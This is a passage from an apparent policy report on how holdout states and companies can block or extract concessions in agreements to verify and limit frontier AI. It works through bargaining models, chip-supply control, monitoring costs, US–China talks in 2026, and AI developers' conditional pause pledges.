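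Russia had the same veto all week and there was no order of signing, so being last does not explain the result. But the other side came to see failure differently during the week. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, according to Stanciuc. Russia could accept having no agreement, since that would leave it free to develop its weapons.

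Russia's delegates may also have committed themselves to a demand before the bargaining started, a tactic that Miettinen and Vanberg model. Løvold reports that the head of the delegation said Moscow had given no authority to accept negotiations of any kind. Other diplomats could not easily check this claim, and if it was true, the delegation could not agree to negotiations however good the counter-offer.

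Russia could have rejected everything but didn't, possibly because a complete collapse might have driven the majority to write a treaty in a forum where Russia had no veto. A weak mandate kept the talks in Geneva for at least two more years.

### Wanting a price and wanting no agreement

A holdout that wants concessions would accept some terms that still leave the other parties better off than having no agreement, while a blocker wants to stop the agreement and would reject all such terms. Which kind a party is depends on how much it would lose by joining compared with how much the others would gain.

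Suppose B has already joined, A would gain 100 if C joined too, and C would lose 70. Any payment from A to C between 70 and 100 would leave both better off. C might ask for 95 and delay the agreement for a year, but a deal is still possible. If C would lose 130, A can't offer enough, however well it negotiates, and C can refuse without bluffing because it prefers no agreement.

Weakening the agreement may not help either. If A and C cut the terms in half, A's gain might fall to 50 and C's loss to 65, so C would still refuse. When gains and losses shrink together, C will accept only a text that does almost nothing. The talks in Geneva went much the same way. The majority removed one obligation after another until Russia had little left to object to. Trimming works better if some parts of an agreement account for much of C's loss but little of A's gain, because A and C could drop those parts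 and keep the rest.

Maryland asked for something that the other states could give without weakening the Articles. Most of Russia's gains in 2001 and 2004 didn't weaken the protocol either, although the extra forest credits loosened its limits slightly. In Geneva, by contrast, Russia objected to the words that would have committed governments to binding rules. The other parties gain nothing by meeting a demand that defeats the purpose of the agreement.

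How strongly a government holds out depends on the agreement and can change over time. Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol because it required little of Russia and the EU had something Russia wanted. Limits on autonomous weapons would have made Russia give up much more in 2026, when it was fighting a war in Ukraine in which AI-assisted weapons were already in use. India seemed likely to block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but two years later its prime minister was talking about not standing in the treaty's way.

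This makes it risky to judge a holdout by what it says. A party that wants concessions may pose as a blocker to get a better offer, and a blocker may pretend to bargain so that the others keep talking instead of going ahead without it. Procedural fights are a warning sign of a blocker, since delay alone usually does little for a party that wants concessions, but such a party may also use them to push for more.

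An offer is a better test of whether a holdout would consent in exchange for something else. If the others offer it something valuable that leaves the agreement intact, and it asks for more, it probably would. In Geneva, the reported concessions were all changes to the text. There is no public sign that anyone offered Russia anything outside the text, such as relief from sanctions. Its refusal is therefore strong evidence that it did not want this agreement on these terms, but weaker evidence that no outside offer would have won its consent.

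## Does an AI verification agreement need every state?

In Geneva, Russia may have accepted a weak mandate because the other governments could have gone ahead elsewhere. An organiser with a fallback can offer the last party less. How much less depends on what the agreement is worth without that party, and on whether the smaller agreement can operate while the talks continue.

In the running example, C gets 50 if A has already paid B and can't recover the money. Suppose inspecting only A's and B's data centres would be worth 70 to A.

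If those inspections are already under way while A negotiates with C, A gets 70 whatever C does. They bargain only over the remaining 30 and split it equally, so C gets 15 and A ends up with 85.

But A and B may be unwilling to start before they know C's answer, perhaps because they would design the inspections differently without C. A then gets nothing while the talks last and has to break them off to collect its 70. The 70 is therefore an outside option, and because it is more than the 50 A would get from an equal split, C has to let A have 70 and keeps 30.

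| Value to A of the regime without C | C's share if that regime already operates | C's share if A must end the talks to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 70 | 15 | 30 |
| 90 | 5 | 10 |

A fallback worth 40 doesn't help A if using it means giving up 50.

These figures assume that C gains nothing by staying outside. If C can stay out and catch up while A and B slow down, and catching up is worth 10 to C, its signature adds only 20 to what the three already have. C gets its 10 plus half of the 20, so its share rises from 15 to 20.

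The value of a partial regime depends on its *coverage*, the share of relevant chips, data centres or developers that it reaches. But higher coverage does not always make a regime more valuable. Inspectors might reach 95% of the world's AI chips and achieve very little if the other 5% are enough to build the system everyone is worried about.

### A halt led by two states

The MIRI Technical Governance Team has drafted an agreement that could start with two members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work on superintelligence. The two would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit others later. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

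Members would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover new models of that scale. Members would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

To enforce the training limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations.

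Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also suggests banning imports of AI services from those countries. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs.

If anyone, member or not, started a project heading for superintelligence, the coalition would begin with sanctions. It could then escalate to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and would face the same measures if it then started such a project.

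Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries, while the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that partial adoption can be enough. The two claims are consistent if the limits have to hold in every country but not every government has to agree to them. For example, a country with no AI chips and no way to get any can't train a frontier model, whether or not it signs.

The case for partial adoption therefore depends on controlling chips. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, the team thinks outsiders would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would also wear out and become obsolete. Inspectors would check that outsiders weren't using members' chips remotely.

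The coalition would have some time to bring in the remaining countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped alone. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that non-members would still cause problems. The coalition would have to pay to monitor them, and the cost per member would be highest at the start, which might discourage small countries from joining. Members could secretly move research to a country without inspectors. Companies outside the coalition could undercut companies inside it, which would then lobby against membership. If one state tried to finish first, members that doubted they could stop it might abandon the halt and race as well.

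Researchers could also emigrate. The team thinks so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful could make a real difference to a project outside the agreement. So a country with hardly any chips could still have something to offer in negotiations, such as a promise not to admit these researchers.

### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends slowing AI development and making it more open. In the scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group, but it presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

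Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, explains how the two governments would check each other in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They find the existing chips, using sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.

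The AI Futures Project forecasts that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips through this search. That seems plausible if Kokotajlo is right that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare.

Plan A assumes that China would hide the remaining 1.5% of chips and use them to train the most dangerous AI it could. The audited centres would still have about 65 times as many chips. Plan A calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. Under these assumptions, 98.5% coverage is nearly as useful as full coverage for the first ten years, but much less useful after that.

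Under Plan A, only the United States and China have to agree at the start. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan doesn't explain how they would settle later disputes. Other countries would join as observers with little say, and would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander considers their entry a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. Kokotajlo lists more countries, eventually including every one with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

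Alexander can leave the chipmaking countries out because he expects them to obey, describing them as "client states kept on very short leashes". He may be too confident. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment under American pressure in 2023, but each government had to adopt its own rules and could have asked for something in return. If their cooperation is essential, they are required parties even if they don't take part in the talks.

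*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a different list of states, assuming that China and all NATO members sign. That list includes the Netherlands but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. Finke also assumes that some states outside the agreement still have a much smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI. This is deliberately pessimistic, since Finke expects the signatories to press the others to join.

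Finke also assumes that members may be unable to prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power, in which case they would need to withdraw quickly. For example, an outsider that was far behind might get enough chips for the largest training run the agreement allows and begin building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice.

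In the MIRI draft, a departing member spends a year dismantling its large clusters. Members can safely accept such a slow exit only if they are confident they can stop outsiders from doing what the agreement forbids. Otherwise, one country's refusal to join could break up the agreement long after the others had signed it.

### Who is needed in practice?

A state can be necessary to the agreement because it has a lot of computing power or because it controls a step in making more. If a state with large data centres is outside the agreement, developers could train a dangerous system there without inspection. If a chipmaking state is outside, it might let others outside the agreement build uninspected data centres too.

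The United States and China are necessary for both reasons. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says it is also vital to include any other country that holds a very large number of advanced chips, and expects most of these to join because they depend heavily on trade with one or both of the leaders. The main suppliers are easier to name:

| State | Its part in making AI chips |
|---|---|
| United States | Designs most AI chips, mainly at Nvidia; Micron makes high-bandwidth memory |
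| Taiwan | TSMC makes almost all the processors, in only a couple of plants |
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the high-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | Supplies silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and other chipmaking equipment |
| China | Is building its own version of each step, so far with slow progress |

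A country outside the agreement that wants to make its own AI chips needs every step of production, so it is in the position of a developer who needs every plot. The coalition only has to keep one essential step out of that country's reach, so these suppliers are not each like the owner of an essential plot. If the United States and South Korea withheld high-bandwidth memory, for example, a factory in Taiwan could still make processors, but they would be much less useful for AI.

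This weakens but doesn't remove each supplier's claim to be indispensable. The coalition's members want chips too, and a quarrel with Taiwan would interrupt their supply. Machines that ASML has already delivered would keep working for some time. Relying on a single barrier is also risky because smugglers are good at getting around them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, yet *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces several routes by which Nvidia chips probably still get there, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. A smaller outsider would have less money and fewer contacts than China, and China would be helping to enforce the controls. But the coalition would probably still want several suppliers on its side in case one barrier failed.

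It can be hard to tell which government controls a given supplier or data centre. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are on Vietnamese territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor its local activity is enough to give a government control.

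If an American company runs a data centre in another country, the US government might be able to order the company to disclose how it uses its chips there, but the host government decides whether foreign inspectors can enter. An agreement therefore needs both governments if it relies on inspectors, but might need only the US government if it relies on the company's own records.

### How the list could grow

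Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 410 in five years. An agreement that could at first safely ignore a country with 1,000 chips would then need that country's cooperation, or some way to stop it from using its chips.

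Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite another estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 7.2. That equals roughly two years of ordinary progress, and the coalition might get no warning of the next jump. This is the main reason they would restrict research as well as chips.

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's launch post disagreed about how serious this danger is for Plan A. One feared that researchers would publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make controls on giant data centres largely useless. Another thought that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on a lot of computing power, so a small laboratory would be unlikely to make such a discovery. If the second commenter is right, the agreement could need only a few states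 for a long time. Plan A includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, but it also calls for publishing AI research, so outsiders would learn of many advances.

Outsiders might also try to train models without large data centres by linking many small computers, but this looks a long way off. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest such training runs have reached about 0.1% of the scale of frontier runs. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model this way would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

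New chip factories would also change the list of states an agreement needs. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, reports that China wants 80% of the chips in its planned network to be Chinese, though its factories may not be able to make enough by 2028. If China succeeds, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose much of their importance, because they could no longer keep advanced chips from outsiders unless China also refused to sell them. China would be no more necessary as a holder of computing power, since any serious agreement already needs it.

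Open-weight models let an outsider skip the most expensive part of developing a model. Anyone can download and modify them, and no government can recall every copy after release. The MIRI draft addresses this by setting a stricter limit, 10^23 operations, on further training of existing models. But a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could escape monitoring, would reach that limit in about five months at half its peak speed.

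If a released model were dangerous without any further training, the coalition would have to control who ran it as well as who trained it. Scher and colleagues note that this would require more invasive measures. Running a model usually takes far fewer chips than training it, so many more countries would be able to wreck an agreement. This is a strong reason to conclude one early, while few states can.

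### If one project is enough

The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that a pause without global coverage can't eliminate the risk, since a single project could defeat the pause.

Suppose A values the regime at 100 if nobody builds superintelligence and at nothing if somebody does. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that C would build it outside the regime, the regime without C is worth 70 to A, and C gets 15 if that regime already operates. If A puts the chance at 90%, the regime without C is worth only 10, and C can get 45. A's estimate could rise because A read a paper about a more efficient algorithm, even if nothing about the inspectors or the chips changed.

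People who disagree about whether an agreement needs every state may be disagreeing about how much an outsider could do with a few thousand chips. Those who think it could do very little can accept 98.5% coverage and ignore most countries, while those who expect a breakthrough have to worry about almost every country and about hidden projects inside member states.

The MIRI team answers that the coalition could stop a dangerous project by force if necessary. The coalition would then not need the outsider's consent, but only if its threat is believable. The team cites sanctions on North Korea and sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and attacking a data centre there would now be extremely dangerous.

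The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose membership Scher and colleagues treat as the minimum to aim for, has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Many people still regard the treaty as a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states low. Scher and colleagues think that one superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so by their standard a halt with the same membership would have to be much better than the treaty at stopping outsiders.

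### Agreements that can start with fewer states

Other AI agreements would lose much less if a state refused to join. Suppose ten countries share reports of AI accidents and near misses, and each country's reports are worth 1 to each of the others. The total value is 90 with all ten countries and 72 with nine, so the tenth adds 18.

The tenth country already receives 9 of that 18 as reports from the others, and the others together receive 9 from it. The split is equal before any payments, so the tenth country has no obvious claim to a concession. If it stays out, it loses nine countries' reports, while each of the others loses only one country's. A country with several leading AI companies would see more accidents, so the others would lose more if it stayed out, but they would still have a useful system.

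Two governments can start joint testing by examining models together and comparing methods. If a third refuses to join, its own models go untested, but what the first two learn is still useful. However, if the two agree to hold back models until the tests are finished, their companies lose time to competitors outside the agreement, and the third government's absence matters as it would in a halt.

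Some agreements need only two parties. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways of verifying them. Either government could block this, but no third country could. Guidelines would restrain AI development much less than a halt would, though preparing to verify them might make a stricter agreement easier to verify later.

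A training halt is the hardest kind of agreement to start with only a few members. It needs every state that could train a system above the limit, except those that the coalition can reliably deny chips or stop by other means. Members are also least willing to begin this kind of agreement while a capable rival remains outside. In the running example, A may therefore have to end the talks before it can use its fallback, which leaves C with 30 instead of 15.

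## How would holdouts shape bargaining over AI verification?

In Piazolo and Vanberg's game, a party can get a better offer by refusing an earlier one, because the others infer from its refusal that failure would not hurt it much. In talks on AI, each government would have to guess how much harm the others expect from an uncontrolled race, and that guess affects how much a holdout can demand in return for signing.

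### The price of seeming unworried

Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating a halt with inspections. If the talks fail, A expects harm worth 60 and B expects harm worth 40. A deal would prevent both harms, so the surplus is 100 and an equal division gives each side 50. The deal saves A 60 and B 40, so A pays B 10 to reach that division.

Now suppose B convinces A that it expects no harm without an agreement. A then sees a surplus of only 60, all of it on A's side, and an equal division means paying B 30. But B does expect harm, so it gains 70, which is the 30 from A plus the 40 of harm it avoids.

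| What A thinks B expects from failure | A pays B | A gains | B really gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 40 (the truth) | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Harm of 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| No harm | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| A benefit of 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

The last row might apply if B seemed to think it would win the race. But if B exaggerated its confidence so much that A believed B would gain more than 60 from failure, A would conclude that it could never offer enough and might stop making offers.

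A can bluff too. If both governments insist that AI poses no danger, neither has any apparent reason to offer the other anything, and they may never start negotiating an agreement worth 100.

A government that sincerely doubted the danger would behave much like a bluffer. It would turn down 10, ask for 30 and give speeches about exaggerated fears, so A would see the same refusal from either. The difference between a doubter and a bluffer matters if inspections are a burden. Suppose B would lose secrecy it values at 15. A sincere doubter that accepted 10 would end up 5 worse off, so it has to refuse. A frightened bluffer that accepted 10 would end up 35 better off, and might eventually give way.

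B's conduct at home might reveal a bluff, since a government that privately feared AI would want to regulate its own laboratories and fund safety research. But B's negotiators might want to keep such measures small or secret until A had signed, in which case the bluff itself would make AI more dangerous. A's best response may be to share evidence. If B's doubts are sincere and A can persuade it that the harm would be 40, what B needs in return for signing falls from 30 to 10. Good evidence would also make a bluff harder to keep up.

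### Who will pay for monitoring?

The parties also have to pay for inspections, and Gan works out how much they would be willing to spend. In the model, a leader and a follower each decide whether to pause AI development or continue it secretly. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the technology is worth another 4, which they normally share equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After the costs of developing or pausing, each country's payoffs are:

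| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other fails to respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a race, but 3.2 if it cheats successfully. Monitoring therefore has to make cheating no better than complying. To do this, inspectors need a good enough chance of discovering cheating within the *response window*, the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance before it loses its position. If they discover it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of discovery is just enough, because cheating then yields about 2.5 on average (68% of 3.2 plus 32% of 1.0), the same as complying.

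A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. But both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need 5.7. Inspectors would have less time to reach the same 32% chance of discovering the cheating, so monitoring becomes more expensive.

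Neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. The necessary monitoring costs each of them 0.86 at the start, 1.20 after a year and 1.46 after 18 months. The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and from then on both would rather race. Gan also tries other assumptions:

| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
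| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |

The 31.8 months is as far as the model goes. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. A race remains possible even when both countries could afford the monitoring. The more general result is that the necessary monitoring can become more expensive even if neither side has cheated and the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

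The spending limit applies to each country separately. Gan doesn't study payments between the countries, but it follows that the country that gains least limits the monitoring budget unless the others compensate it. In the 60 and 40 example, if A and B split the cost of inspections equally, B will agree to spend at most 40. The budget then can't exceed 80, although the deal is worth 100 in total. If B claims to expect no harm, it will have trouble explaining why it would pay for inspections at all, so its bluff could leave both countries with weaker monitoring.

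Compensation can make an agreement last much longer. In one variation, Gan gives the leader 60% of the control instead of half. The leader then gains 1.62 from the pause and the follower only 1.38. The follower is also more tempted to cheat, and the agreement can last only 2.9 months. By the same formulas, a payment of 0.12 from the leader, which the follower would lose if it cheated, would equalise their gains and extend the agreement to about month 11.

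### What could a holdout ask for?

A holdout need not ask for money. In talks on AI verification, it could make at least six other demands, some of which would damage the agreement itself:

| Demand | Cost to the other parties | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Access to advanced chips | Chips they could have used or sold elsewhere | Small if inspectors can monitor the chips, serious if not |
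| Relief from export controls | Lost leverage and a smaller technical lead | Makes chips harder to track |
| Exemption for military sites | Little direct cost | Leaves some computing power unchecked |
| Weaker inspections | None, and may even save money | Makes cheating harder to detect |
| A higher training limit | More dangerous models | Little direct effect |
| A veto in the governing body | Little at first | Can block inspections or new rules later |

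A demand for less monitoring can do more harm than a demand for a transfer, even though it is easier to grant. By Gan's figures, each country is about 0.64 better off at the start of the pause than in a race, even after paying for monitoring, so the leader could give the follower 0.5 and still prefer the agreement. If the follower instead asked for half as much monitoring, agreeing would save each country 0.43 but lower the chance of catching a cheat in time from 32% to 17%. Cheating would then be worth about 2.8 on average, more than the 2.5 from keeping the pause, so neither country could trust the other to keep it.

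Chips are a mixed case because a follower with more of them can do more research of its own. In another of Gan's variations, the follower does about twice as much of its own research and copies less from the leader, so it is no faster at first. It could still catch up in 9.1 months instead of 12, and the agreement could last only 8 months. The leader could reduce this danger by supplying access to chips in data centres that its inspectors could enter, rather than the chips themselves.

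The effect of exempting military sites from inspection depends on how many chips they hold. If they held 5% of all chips, on top of the 1.5% that Plan A assumes would stay hidden, the inspected data centres would have only about 14 times as many chips as the uninspected ones, instead of 65 times.

A state could also have an honest reason to ask for this exemption. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model counts the resources that monitoring uses but not this security risk. A military might therefore gain much less from an agreement than the model implies, even if it feared AI as much as anyone.

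Raising the training limit can remove much of the protection that inspections are meant to provide, while leaving the inspectors' work almost unchanged. Raising the MIRI draft's limit from 10^24 to 10^25 operations would permit about as much extra capability as two years of algorithmic progress, if the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year.

### Does the leader or the follower hold out?

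A Plan A author at the AI Futures Project, replying to a critic, wrote that the party falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal than the leader. If so, the leader is the more likely holdout, because its disagreement payoff (what it expects to get without an agreement) is higher.

Gan's variation with unequal control suggests the opposite, because the follower gains less in it. The two views differ mainly about what would happen without a deal. Gan assumes that the follower would have the same share of control in a race as during a pause, so a pause protects it only from the shared danger and leaves it in second place. If the follower would instead have 40% under the agreement but only 10% in a race, then by the same formulas it would gain 2.10 from the agreement and the leader only 0.90. That follower would also find the agreement hard to enforce, because it would have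 so little to win from a race that it might not resume racing even if it caught the leader cheating.

US–Chinese diplomacy in 2026 offers some evidence, although neither government has publicly proposed a verification agreement to the other. During President Trump's visit to China in May, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, while China preferred technical discussions to political ones. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

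Trump said nearly the opposite on 26 September, just after hosting President Xi in Washington. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said the United States was ahead by a lot and would not be "putting on brakes", and compared warnings about AI to hoaxes.

The Washington summit produced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. But the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and China did not want one side to set the definition alone, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. In mid-November, the two sides still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert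 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said that AI must remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

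These public statements are only weak evidence that the leader is reluctant and the follower willing. Xi risks little by praising cooperation when nobody is asking to inspect Chinese data centres. Trump may have been bargaining, speaking to American voters or saying what he believed. Each side's supporters describe the other as the one that needs a deal. The 60 and 40 example would lead us to expect this, but they would also say it if they were sincere and confident.

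The trade dispute gives a better idea of what each side might ask for. Washington expanded its technology restrictions on China only days before the Shenzhen meeting. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that stopping further export controls was very important for China. China also has leverage, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. According to Huxiu, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said before the September summit that chip controls were not on the agenda. If the two governments ever negotiate over verification, relief from those controls would be an obvious request for China to make, but the United States has so far kept it out of the AI talks.

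It's also unclear how far behind China is, or will be. The critic of Plan A put the American lead at perhaps eight months, was unsure whether it would grow or narrow, and noted that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. A confident China might see no need for an intrusive deal. The Plan A author conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but added that it would make the United States more likely to want one.

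Closer rivals have less time to respond to each other's cheating, so the leader might start to want an agreement just as verification becomes too expensive. In Gan's example, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring the follower from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay unless monitoring became cheaper.

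### Leverage after signature

Bargaining continues after the parties sign, because a member that can leave can ask for something in return for staying. Suppose A and B sign on the original terms, with A paying B 10. B then builds data centres, as the agreement allows, and two years later a collapse would cost A 80 and B only 20. This strengthens B's bargaining position and weakens A's, so at renewal an equal division of the same total of 100 has A paying B 30.

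A threat to leave works only if the other members believe it. Gan's basic example assumes that a country would restart development after catching a cheat. But when Gan uses Plan A's much higher risks, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. No amount of monitoring would then deter a cheat, because getting caught would have no consequences. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the usual cost of monitoring, the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

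Fear of AI gives a government a reason to want an agreement, but it can also make the government's threats to leave less believable. A member that seems unworried could make that threat more convincingly, which gives it another reason to bluff.

Renewals also become more fragile as monitoring costs rise. At the start of Gan's basic example, each country is 0.64 better off than in a race. That advantage falls to 0.30 after a year and 0.04 after 18 months. If the follower asked for an extra 0.2 at each review, then after a year the leader would still be better off agreeing than racing, but after 18 months it would not. Gan doesn't model repeated renewals, but notes that they could make cooperation easier because cheating would put future gains at risk.

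A change of government can also reopen an agreement. The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not survive the next change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Members also have to revise the compute limits. If algorithms improve at the same rate, a limit of 10^24 operations will after two years permit a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 at the start. A member that wants looser rules can therefore block every change and wait. If the limit falls automatically unless all members agree to keep it, a member that wants strict rules has the advantage. When drafters choose what happens in a deadlock, they also decide who will be able to hold out later.

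### The dispute over Plan A's procedures

The critic's main objection to Plan A is that it barely explains how governments would decide what to permit. It does explain in detail how they would see each other's computing power, and how each could destroy the other's if it accepted losing its own.

In Plan A's example from 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, the world bans practices that most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

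The critic argues that agreements should leave countries less to fight over, as the dispute procedures of the World Trade Organization are supposed to do. Governments would hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to a rival without knowing how they would settle disagreements. The critic also suspects that the missing dispute procedure would be hard to agree on, since one that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

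The Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would be a big improvement on the present situation, even with little structure.

The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign, and that governments could use their power to destroy computing equipment to pursue other goals. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from a mutual shutdown, or could win concessions on trade or territory just by threatening one. The critic added that nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

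The author's reply is a reasonable defence of Plan A against having no agreement at all, but it doesn't solve the holdout problem. If every new technique needs a fresh bargain between presidents, whichever country would suffer less from a breakdown can use each dispute to ask for more. A written procedure would help only if no member could block it. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, which required consensus.

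## Can one AI company hold up an agreement among developers?

Companies, like governments, can be holdouts. A few companies do most of the work on advanced AI, and several have said they would slow down if their competitors did too.

Suppose four companies each promise to slow down if the other three do. If one refuses, the condition in the other three promises fails, and all four can continue at full speed without breaking their word. The agreement therefore needs every company's consent, although none has a formal veto. A company can block it without holding out for better terms. If each company is 80% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all four agree is about 41%, and with eight companies it falls to 17%. Even if all four are willing, each can keep waiting for the other three to move first.

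### What have the developers promised?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given one of the most explicit promises. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes its statement that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", on condition that the other leading developers did the same and let outsiders check. Other statements differ in whose conduct matters and how anyone would check it:

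| Developer and date | Whose conduct matters | What it promises | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other relevant organisations | May adopt some safeguards only if they do | Not specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Any developer releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own requirements, and would announce it | OpenAI judges for itself |
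| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, January 2026 | Every company and country | Would support a pause | Not specified |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Expects that it would slow down or pause | Each verifies that the others have stopped |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies in democratic countries, then the rest of the world | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Outside evaluators inside each company |
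| OpenAI, November 2026 | Every frontier developer | Limits on capability that rise only with adequate safeguards | Not specified |

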